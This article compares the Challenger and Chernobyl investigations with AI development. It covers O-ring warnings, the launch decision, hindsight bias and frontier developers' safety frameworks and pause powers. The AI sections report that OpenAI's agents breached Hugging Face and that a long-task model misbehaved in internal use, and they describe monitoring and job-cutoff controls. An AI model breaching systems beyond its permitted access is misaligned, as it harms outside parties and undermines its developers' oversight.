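# The Challenger and Chernobyl investigations and their use in AI development

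## The two accidents, their investigators and the AI companies compared with them

The American space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in flight on 28 January 1986, and reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April. Official bodies investigated both accidents, and later inquiries disputed or revised the first findings. Scholars have since used the unusually full record to explain how organisations come to harm through dangers that some of their own people knew about. The term "safety culture" entered nuclear engineering through the Chernobyl reports. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger* introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for the step-by-step acceptance of a condition that an organisation's own standards once ruled out.

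Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed these ideas. The comparison with the two accidents became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had missed earlier warnings. The strength of the comparison depends partly on what the accident investigators could establish and partly on how an AI company makes decisions.

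### The two accidents

*Challenger* lifted off from Florida on an unusually cold morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard, including a schoolteacher. Most of the thrust at lift-off came from two solid rocket boosters, each built in segments with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. The Rogers Commission, in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, traced the loss to the joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster, where the seals failed and let hot gas escape. The gas burned into the external tank that held the shuttle's liquid fuel, the tank gave way, and aerodynamic forces tore the orbiter apart. Cold had stiffened the rubber, and engineers had been discussing trouble with the joints for years.

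Chernobyl's operators were running reactor 4 at low power to test a turbine generator when a power surge destroyed the reactor. Two workers died from the explosion. A further 134 emergency responders developed acute radiation syndrome, according to Germany's radiation protection office, the BfS, and 28 of them died within four months. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to cool the fuel. In the state the operators had brought it to, water turning to steam sped up the reaction, and the control rods, meant to shut the reaction down, could at first add to it as they entered the core. Nobody knows for certain what began the surge. Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in its report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that the rods' entry probably contributed decisively.

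### What each kind of inquiry can establish

President Reagan created the Rogers Commission six days after the *Challenger* accident. He asked it to find the probable cause and make recommendations, and its chairman, the former secretary of state William Rogers, promised a full report within 120 days. A presidential commission has a short deadline, good access to official papers and enough standing to make an agency answer. By its own count, the commission interviewed more than 160 people and examined almost 6,300 documents. The approach worked very well for finding a physical cause. The investigators considered the external tank, the main engines, the orbiter, the payload and sabotage, checked each against flight data and wreckage, and eliminated them until only one booster joint remained.

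The Rogers Commission was in a weaker position when it investigated decisions, which leave no wreckage to examine. It also depended heavily on NASA, the agency under investigation. More than 1,300 NASA employees worked on the inquiry, although in mid-February the commission asked the agency to keep anyone involved in the launch decision off its internal teams. The commission explained in the preface to its report that it had chosen not to review budgets or intrude on the duties of Congress. It did investigate pressure on the launch schedule, but not the funding decisions behind that pressure.

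The House Committee on Science and Technology went further than the commission in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), which drew on the commission's entire database and on ten hearings with 60 witnesses. The committee had itself authorised the shuttle's funds, and its members conceded that they, the rest of Congress and the administration had all contributed to production pressure, which is the pull of schedules, costs and competition on decisions about safety. Because this admission went against the committee's own interest, it deserves some weight, probably more than if the committee had blamed only NASA. Working from largely the same documents, the committee agreed with the commission about the joint but disagreed about what had chiefly gone wrong in the management of the shuttle.

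The first international account of Chernobyl came from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the IAEA. Such a panel can draw on specialists from many countries, but it has no power to search a government's files or summon its engineers. In August 1986 INSAG's members heard Soviet scientists explain the accident at a meeting in Vienna, and the two sides then prepared an agreed text, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Six years later, INSAG acknowledged that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to construct alternatives. It had also lacked the evidence to judge whether the rules the operators were accused of breaking were suited to the reactor. After receiving fuller Soviet reports, INSAG shifted much of the emphasis from the operators to the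 reactor's design. An expert panel of this kind can test whether an account is physically coherent, but it depends on the people who supply the account to make it complete.

Sociologists and historians study an accident later, with no deadline and no investigative powers. They read documents in the order people wrote them and ask what each person knew and believed at the time. Vaughan worked this way, largely from papers the commission had collected. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of *Power to Explore* by the historians of the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, uses the same method. The method can show why a decision looked reasonable to those who made it, which an inquiry into the cause may have little reason to ask. However, it cannot test a rocket joint, and it also relies on memory. Much of what Marshall's managers told the historians and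 the commission dates from after the accident, when they had reputations to defend.

### Judging a warning after the event

The Marshall historians complained that the 1986 investigators "tended to read history backwards" and passed over favourable evidence about the joint. Before the shuttle first flew, some pressure tests had shown leaks but full firings of the motor had not, and managers gave the firings more weight. In hindsight, the pressure tests seem more important.

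This is a charge of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once one knows its outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave volunteers a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to judge from it how probable each of four outcomes had been. Volunteers who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average. Those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. Groups told that one of the other three outcomes had occurred also gave that outcome a higher probability. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias persisted.

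A later experiment comes closer to what an accident inquiry does. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski described a city that had to decide whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, as a precaution against flooding. Of the people given only what the city knew beforehand, 24 per cent thought a flood likely enough to justify the expense. Of those who also learned that a flood had followed, 57 per cent judged the city negligent for not paying. A third group was told of the flood but also instructed to guard against hindsight, and 56 per cent of them still found the city negligent. So an investigator can know about the bias, sincerely try to set the outcome aside, and still be affected by it.

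The difficulty affects every judgement that somebody "ignored" a warning, because the word makes two claims. The first is that a person gave the warning, on a certain date and in certain words, which can be checked in the records. The second is that the warning deserved belief at the time, ahead of everything else competing for attention. This is an estimate of probability, and knowing the outcome inflates it. Warnings did have to compete for attention at NASA. The House Committee on Science and Technology worried that the agency's internal communications spread too much information with too little sorting by importance, so that recipients had trouble finding what mattered. An investigator who already knows which joint failed can go straight to the memos about that joint, and may never count the memos that raised worries about parts that held. Witnesses have the same problem, since everyone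 the commission interviewed knew how the flight had ended.

Outsiders can still fault a decision. A document written before the accident shows what its writer feared at the time, so hindsight did not invent those fears. Two Marshall engineers wrote in January 1978 that the joint needed urgent attention to prevent a catastrophic failure, and Soviet staff identified the control-rod defect at another plant in 1983. Hindsight can mislead when outsiders infer from "they had been told" that "they should have acted". The best check on that inference is how the same organisation treated comparable warnings, including those that came to nothing. The Marshall historians arguably err in the opposite direction. They reason that the centre's engineers and managers believed the joints were safe and did not predict the accident, and therefore could not have prevented it. But people can hold a sincere belief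 carelessly, and the dispute is about whether the engineers and managers had tested theirs hard enough.

### How a frontier developer works

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Work on a model starts with a training run, in which large numbers of specialised chips adjust the model's internal values over weeks or months. The model first learns from a large amount of text and other data. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, often by writing and running code, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The model is already operating software at this stage, so an accident can happen well before any customer uses the product.

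Along the way, staff run evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, or what it tends to do, such as deceiving its users. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that their shared elements include a timetable for evaluations (for example during training, before release and after it) and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before its safeguards are ready. The policies differ in detail, and a commitment to halt does not by itself specify who gives the order.

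The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company makes release decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group has no veto, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework sets two thresholds. At the lower one, "High", OpenAI commits not to deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

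A company's own staff usually use a model between training and release, which can expose problems the evaluations missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how OpenAI gave some employees a model trained to work on long tasks. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures.

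Detailed company plans for stopping a training run are more recent. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that, after the Hugging Face breach, it had paused running its frontier models on research computers for certain jobs, including those in which a model could execute code. It also extended its automatic monitoring to more of what models do with software tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the affected work when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access and had a system that could cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Other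 developers do not necessarily accept that they need to stop in the same circumstances. According to Axios, Anthropic holds that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause.

All these powers to stop belong to the company itself. It also has legal duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers those under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. Neither law requires a regulator's permission for a training run or a release. The developer therefore decides who bears the burden of proof before an operation goes ahead, those who say it is safe or those who say it is not. In September 2026 OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposed placing the burden on those who want to proceed. Developers, it said, should have structured safety documentation before they continue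 any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and conceded that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour of a complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

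## The O-ring warnings and the decision to launch, 1977 to 1986

### How the booster joint worked

Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the shuttle's boosters, shipped them to Florida by rail in segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. The joints made there were called field joints. In each one, a steel rim (the tang) at the bottom of the upper segment slid into a U-shaped channel (the clevis) at the top of the lower segment. Two O-rings, each 0.280 inch (7 millimetres) thick, lay one behind the other along the path that leaking gas would take. Putty filled the space between the rings and the burning propellant. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the putty outward and compress the air ahead of it, which would drive the first ring, the primary, into the gap it had to close. The secondary ring was a backup.

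Thiokol's engineers had modelled the joint on that of the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket with a single O-ring in each joint. They expected the pressure inside the motor to press tang and clevis together and tighten the seal. Instead, the pressure bent the two halves of the joint apart, because the steel wall on either side was thinner and more flexible than the joint and bulged outward. Engineers called this joint rotation. The Rogers Commission calculated that in the joint that failed on *Challenger*, the gap would have widened by 0.029 inch at the primary ring and 0.017 inch at the secondary within 0.6 seconds of ignition. The primary ring had to seal early in that interval. If it sealed late, hot gas could blow past it, and by then the secondary ring might also have lost contact with the metal.

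### Warnings before the first flight, 1977 to 1980

Thiokol discovered joint rotation in September 1977, when it filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The case held, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch and both O-rings leaked. Thiokol reported the result to NASA's Marshall centre and played down its importance. According to *The Challenger Accident*, the company's engineers pointed out that the same rings had gone through 20 cycles of pressure and release and leaked only in the last few. They thought careful assembly and thin metal shims would keep the joint tight enough.

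Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed. In a report of 21 October 1977 he called "no change" unacceptable and recommended redesigning the tang. Ray then wrote two memos that his superior, John Miller, signed and sent to Glenn Eudy, Marshall's chief engineer for the motor. The first, in January 1978, was the warning of catastrophic failure already mentioned. In the second, a year later, they called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" and added that in tests the secondary ring had come right off its sealing surface. George Hardy, then manager of the booster project, received a copy. The Rogers Commission found no reply from Eudy, and Thiokol apparently never saw either memo. In February 1979 Ray also took the measurements to two O-ring manufacturers, who told him that the gap was larger than any they had encountered.

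By early 1979, the project manager had received the objection, but headquarters and the contractor had not. Marshall's managers kept the design. Ray and Miller had asked for a new joint on future hardware but had not recommended grounding the existing motors. At this stage no damage to the rings was considered acceptable, since nobody at Thiokol or NASA expected hot gas to touch them.

In 1980 a NASA committee reviewing the shuttle for flight asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including firings with the propellant at 40 to 90°F. Programme officials answered that the tests already done or planned were enough. That November, NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could kill the crew but it had a backup. In the same entry NASA admitted that nobody knew whether the backup would seal once the motor had passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. Arnold Aldrich,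 who managed the shuttle programme at the time of the accident, told the commission that, based on this wording, he would have rated the joint Criticality 1 rather than 1R.

### From no damage to an allowance of 0.090 inch

The shuttle first flew in April 1981. After its second flight, that November, engineers took apart a recovered booster and found that gas had burned 0.053 inch into a primary O-ring, almost a fifth of its thickness. They found no deeper erosion in a field joint on any later flight. Marshall notified headquarters but did not raise the damage at the top-level review before the next launch or enter it in its own problem-tracking system. The engineers blamed holes in the putty and tried to improve how crews applied it.

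These flight readiness reviews were the main way to pass a warning up the hierarchy. The contractor certified its hardware to the project managers at Marshall (Level III), who reported to the programme office in Houston (Level II). The final review, about two weeks before launch, took place at Level I, under the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. Presentations usually became shorter and more general at each higher level.

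Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring, and on 17 December they changed the rating to Criticality 1. Shuttle rules required a backup for such a part, so the programme needed a waiver, a formal decision to proceed without meeting a safety requirement. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Officials in Huntsville, Houston and Washington had all handled the paperwork, so the loss of the "redundant" rating was no secret, but most of them still believed the secondary ring would work as a backup. Glynn Lunney, who approved the waiver in Houston, told the commission he had assumed that it would work except when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Neither the new rating nor the waiver limited the problem to those cases. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall continued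 to list the joint as 1R.

The tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, where the booster's nozzle was attached. This time Thiokol filed a problem report and calculated a limit. It estimated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inch of a ring, almost a third of its thickness. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch cut out of it had still held pressure. On 30 March, Level I approved the next launch on that basis, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" where none had been allowed before.

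Lawrence Mulloy, who had succeeded Hardy as booster project manager, later told the commission that the margin was wide. He said a test ring had sealed with 0.125 inch missing, while the worst erosion in a field joint was 0.053 inch, which gave a safety factor of about two and a half. A member of the commission's staff replied that the readiness reviews had compared 0.090 inch with 0.095, a margin of about 5 per cent. The reviews' figure is the better guide to safety because it was based on the worst erosion Thiokol thought possible, whereas Mulloy's was based on the worst that had occurred. But even the reviews' figure set no limit on the erosion of a ring that failed to seal in the first place.

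The leak test for the booster joints made their O-rings more likely to burn. Crews checked each joint by forcing gas between its two rings, and over time they raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch so that the putty could not mask a leak. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which directed jets of hot gas at the primary ring at ignition. As the test pressure rose, the share of flights with damaged nozzle joints went from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent. Thiokol and Marshall understood the connection and accepted it, because a weaker test could pass a ring that did not seal. In April 1984 NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, asked for a formal review of how the joints were sealed. Marshall and Thiokol gave their full answer in August 1985.

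### The cold flight, Boisjoly's memo and the six waivers

On 24 January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far. Gas blew past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time a secondary ring showed heat damage. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, found the grease between the rings blackened "just like coal". In February Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this blow-by more likely, but it described the condition as acceptable and the cold spell as the worst in Florida's history. Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall. The analysis had been reduced to a single chart, with no mention of temperature, when it reached Level I on 21 February.

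In June, Thiokol opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found worse damage. The primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had then eroded the secondary ring by 0.032 inch. In July Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which under Marshall's rules blocked further flights until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, reasoning that a leak check at only 100 pounds had missed a faulty ring and that a check at 200 pounds would catch the next one. He placed no constraint on the field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later pointed out to him that if the erosion analysis had been so wrong about the nozzle joint, the similar analysis of the field joint should also have been suspect. Two years after the hearings,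 Mulloy told an interviewer that if there had been a fatal error of engineering judgement, it was accepting the damage from that April flight.

Boisjoly had seen the same danger at the time. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that if a primary ring in a field joint failed in this way, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a dedicated team to solve the problem but did not ask Thiokol to stop flights. Lund announced a task force in August, but it had only five full-time engineers and struggled to get parts and tests. To get more money from NASA, Thiokol would have had to request an engineering change and so acknowledge that its design had failed. Marshall's officials said that none of them saw the memos in which Boisjoly and his colleagues complained.

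On 9 August, Thiokol sent Marshall measurements of how the O-ring rubber behaved in the cold. Engineers had compressed an O-ring between metal plates, then separated the plates at roughly the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they ended the test. On 19 August, the two organisations briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying. They left out the effect of cold, and Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence about it, according to *The Challenger Accident*.

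By the end of 1985, NASA was judging O-ring damage by whether it fell within past experience. The flight of 26 November had erosion in both nozzle joints, and two weeks later Mulloy reported "No 61-B Flight Anomalies" to headquarters. He later explained that NASA had come to expect erosion and so no longer treated it as an anomaly. Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from this sequence of events.

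Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, and Aldrich in Houston did not know about the launch constraint or the waivers. Thiokol's witnesses said that they had not known about the constraint either, although the company's letters cited the number of the record that contained it. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems while its own task force was still working on them. When the commission asked Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, why he had done so, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's director of engineering had wanted long-open items off the list. An official marked the problems closed on 23 January 1986, and *Challenger* flew five days later with no waiver on record. Mulloy said that the entry was a mistake and that it explained why the constraint had not come up in *Challenger*'s readiness review. That explanation is doubtful,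 at least for the headquarters review, which took place on 15 January, eight days before the entry.

### The teleconferences of 27 January 1986

High winds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled for 9:38 the next morning. The forecast temperature at launch was about 26°F. In Utah, Robert Ebeling, who managed the task force, called together Boisjoly and other engineers, and they agreed that the rings would be far colder than on any earlier flight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, arranged a call with Marshall. He told his colleagues in Utah that the decision should be an engineering one and that they should be ready to recommend a minimum temperature.

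People on the first call, at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, understood Thiokol differently. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, and he urged his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. That evening, at a motel, he and Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about the concern, and Lucas asked them to keep him informed.

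The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the launch site in Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold might delay the primary O-ring from sealing until the secondary ring could no longer be relied on, because cold rubber is harder and recovers its shape more slowly. Thiokol expected the secondary to seal if the primary failed in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, but the chance fell between 0.17 and 0.33 seconds and was slight after that. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said that he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

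Marshall's managers had some reasonable objections. Fifty-three degrees was simply the coldest temperature yet flown, and nobody had shown that the joint became unsafe just below it. Gas had also blown past primary rings on a flight at 75°F the previous October. Four motors fired on the ground at 47 to 52°F had shown no blow-by, though technicians had packed the putty in those motors by a method they could not use on flight motors. Mulloy also cited two tests in which rings had sealed at 30°F, but these used a test device, not an actual joint. He complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch and asked whether it wanted him to wait until April. Hardy, by now a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

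Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol took about thirty. During the break, McDonald made what was probably the best case for delay to the Marshall managers with him in Florida. He said that even if 53°F was arbitrary, he understood that the motor was supposed to be qualified for 40 to 90°F, and the forecast was well below that. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because that much propellant would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold, whatever happened to the seals. His colleagues in Utah did not hear this exchange. The last thing they had heard from him was a remark about the secondary ring that most people took as support for launching.

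In Utah, Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said a management decision was necessary. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four vice-presidents in the room agreed to recommend launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst earlier erosion. They also reasoned that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed, although NASA had formally stopped counting on that backup in 1982.

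At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Ben Powers, an engineer at Marshall, had told two superiors that it was too cold to launch, but neither passed this on, and Powers did not feel free to bypass them. Thiokol's managers did not mention that their engineers still objected.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to satisfy Marshall that its motors were ready to fly. That night, he said, its managers had tried to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, observed that they could never have proved it, because five of the six field joints held the next morning. Mulloy denied that the burden of proof had shifted to those who wanted to wait. He said he had questioned a contractor's data as he would at any review, and that Hardy had in effect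 left Thiokol with a veto. Both accounts may be honest. But even if Marshall was only as sceptical as usual, Thiokol was now proposing a delay, so doubt about its data counted in favour of launching.

The O-ring concern went no higher than Marshall. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to discuss ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. When a commissioner later asked Reinartz whether he had decided not to take the issue to Level II, he replied, "That is correct, sir." Mulloy argued that the issue concerned one component, that Marshall and Thiokol had settled it, and that it broke no launch criterion. A written criterion covered the weather where the ships were waiting, so Aldrich heard that night that the parachutes might be lost, but no criterion covered the temperature of the joint.

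Lucas learned of the outcome at 5 a.m. and saw Kilminster's signed recommendation, but he was outside the formal launch chain and told neither Aldrich nor Moore. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas added that he would not have launched had he known. That claim was easier to make after the accident, so it deserves less weight than the fact that nobody had told him.

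### What the temperature data showed

During the call, the dispute over temperature centered on two flights with blow-by, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. The Rogers Commission later drew two charts to show what this comparison left out. The first plotted only the seven flights with damaged field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which show no obvious pattern. The second added the flights without damage, which are needed to work out how often damage occurred at a given temperature. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

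A rough calculation shows how strong the pattern was. The boosters from the fourth flight sank before anyone could inspect them, which leaves 23 flights, seven of them with damage. If temperature had made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250. However, all four cold flights came after crews had raised the leak-check pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds, so the pressure may have caused the damage instead. The commission's list of joints makes it possible to check this.

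| Joint temperature | Leak-check pressure (pounds per square inch) | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 50 or 100 | 8 | 1 |
| 66°F or above | 200 | 11 | 2 |
| 63°F or below | 200 | 4 | 4 |

The higher pressure made little difference to the field joints in warm weather, but at that same pressure, cold made a large difference. The probability of that split arising by chance is about 1 in 90. The numbers of flights are small, and damage to a ring is not the same as failure of the joint. Still, anyone with a list of flights and temperatures could have done this arithmetic in January 1986, and neither Thiokol nor NASA did.

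Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, went further and used only information from before the accident. They fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity, to the record of O-ring damage and temperature. They then estimated the probability that a field joint would fail catastrophically. At 31°F, the temperature they took for the launch, it was at least 13 per cent. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to around 2 per cent. The 13 per cent figure is imprecise because it extrapolates to 22 degrees below any previous flight. Even so, the estimates suggest that *Challenger* would more likely than not have survived that morning, and the managers would then have had another success to cite. They also suggest that the engineers' proposed limit would have left a dangerous joint in service, since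 a 2 per cent risk on a mild day is one catastrophe in 50 launches.

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an authority on the visual display of data, argued that Thiokol's engineers may have been partly to blame for not showing the link between temperature and O-ring damage, which was easy to find. He thought they had the right conclusion but scattered the evidence over more than a dozen charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte drew the missing chart, using an index of damage, and contended that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

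The philosopher Wade Robison, with Boisjoly and two students, replied to Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They objected that he had used temperatures the engineers did not have, mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and plotted the wrong effect. The engineers feared blow-by, which shows that a ring has sealed late, but Tufte's index combined it with other kinds of damage.

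The point about air temperature is correct but does not justify the decision to launch. When the Rogers Commission counted by air temperature, it found damage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above and on all three below, which is much the same pattern. The objection about blow-by is more serious. On the commission's list, only two flights before *Challenger* had blow-by in a field joint, the same two, at 53°F and 75°F, that Thiokol and Marshall argued over by telephone. Even a perfect chart of blow-by alone would have left the engineers relying on a bench test and Boisjoly's observation that the soot from the colder flight was blacker and more extensive.

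Tufte's chart would probably have helped, since Mulloy and Hardy repeatedly pointed to the lack of any visible link between temperature and damage. But the engineers' charts had already convinced Lund and Kilminster, who began the evening by recommending against the launch. A demand for proof changed their minds, and a scatterplot with no flights below 53°F could not have proved what would happen at 30°F.

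## What the American inquiries of 1986 concluded

In June 1986, the Rogers Commission named the failed joint as the cause of the accident and the decision to launch as the "contributing cause". It called that decision flawed because the officials who made it, chiefly Jesse Moore in Washington and Arnold Aldrich in Houston, did not know about the recent history of the O-rings or Thiokol's objections. They also did not clearly understand that Rockwell, which built the orbiter, thought ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to launch. The commissioners thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

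### Concerns that stayed at Marshall

The commission criticised Marshall's managers for tending to keep serious problems to themselves and try to solve them internally. It also found that no rule required every level of management to consider launch constraints or decisions to waive them.

Mulloy disputed the charge of secrecy. When Rogers asked him whom he had told about the O-rings, he answered, "Everyone, sir." The commissioners then searched several inches of paperwork from *Challenger*'s readiness reviews and found no mention of the subject. Aldrich had searched the older reviews and found one proper discussion of erosion, from 1984, and a reference back to it in early 1985. After that there were only notes that erosion had occurred again and was of no concern. Mulloy may well have believed his answer, since he and his colleagues had reported the problem upward at one time or another,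 though they reported less each time.

Aldrich described other ways the news could have reached him. Marshall had briefed headquarters on the joints in August 1985 without involving his office. It had also ordered new motor casings to test a better joint, with money that came directly from headquarters. Aldrich said the order would have alerted him if he had controlled that budget. Marshall also did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so it never filed the reports that would have informed Houston of each case.

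The commission's most contentious finding was that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". The testimony about their motive is mixed. Lund said that Marshall's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed, but Mason said it had made little difference to him. The House Committee on Science and Technology estimated that Thiokol was in line for an incentive fee of about $75 million under a contract that rewarded low costs. However, the same contract allowed NASA to penalise Thiokol if a booster caused an accident, so the company also had a financial reason not to launch.

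### The missing safety staff

After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on 27 January, and none sat on the team that managed the countdown.

NASA had a safety programme, but it had too few staff and was poorly placed within the organisation. The chief engineer at headquarters had overall charge of it and a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance worked for the director responsible for developing the hardware. A panel on crew safety met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but NASA merged it into another body in 1981, and its work lapsed.

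In March 1983 NASA also stopped requiring Marshall to report flight safety problems and trends to the programme office in Houston. Houston's own director of safety had proposed the change, and later explained that he had wanted to streamline reporting for a shuttle that was now "operational". In 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent its monthly list of open problems to many people, but only one of them, an engineer in flight control, was in Houston.

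The commission thought that a working safety office would have noticed the trend in O-ring damage. Its list of joints shows field-joint damage on one of the eight flights inspected before 1984 and on six of the next 15. (The commission wrote that the later share was more than half, which is too high.) Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, admitted that his office had the data but had never assembled it properly. If it had, he said, "the data just jumps off the page at you". Five weeks after the accident, Marshall's problem reports still listed the joint as having a backup.

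It is less clear that having safety staff present would have changed the decisions. The reliability and quality director from the chief engineer's office attended the August 1985 briefing at headquarters, and no one there, including him, proposed to stop flying. A safety official may add little if he sees the same charts as everyone else and has no analysis of his own.

### The flight schedule

NASA had promoted the shuttle as a cheap and routine way to reach space, which required frequent flights. The House committee put the programme's fixed costs at about $1.2 billion a year and the cost of each additional flight at around $60 million. On those figures, a flight costs about $193 million at nine flights a year and $110 million at 24. Each launch still added to NASA's total costs, but the agency had promised its customers a low price per flight.

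NASA never flew as often as it planned. In 1976 it predicted 49 flights for fiscal year 1984 and 58 for 1985. By August 1983, it had cut those plans to nine and 12, and it flew four and eight. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA flew nine missions in calendar year 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. The commission doubted that NASA could have flown all 15. The two simulators could train crews for only 12 to 15 flights a year. Managers had put off buying spare parts, so technicians took 45 parts from other orbiters to get *Challenger* ready.

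The strain had already caused one near miss. On 6 January 1986, operators accidentally drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from another shuttle's external tank minutes before its planned launch. They were 11 hours into their third 12-hour night shift in a row. The countdown stopped 31 seconds before lift-off. The House committee wrote that the shuttle might not have reached orbit if the countdown had continued.

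The schedule also left little time to learn from each flight. NASA held *Challenger*'s main readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters four days later and found erosion in a field joint.

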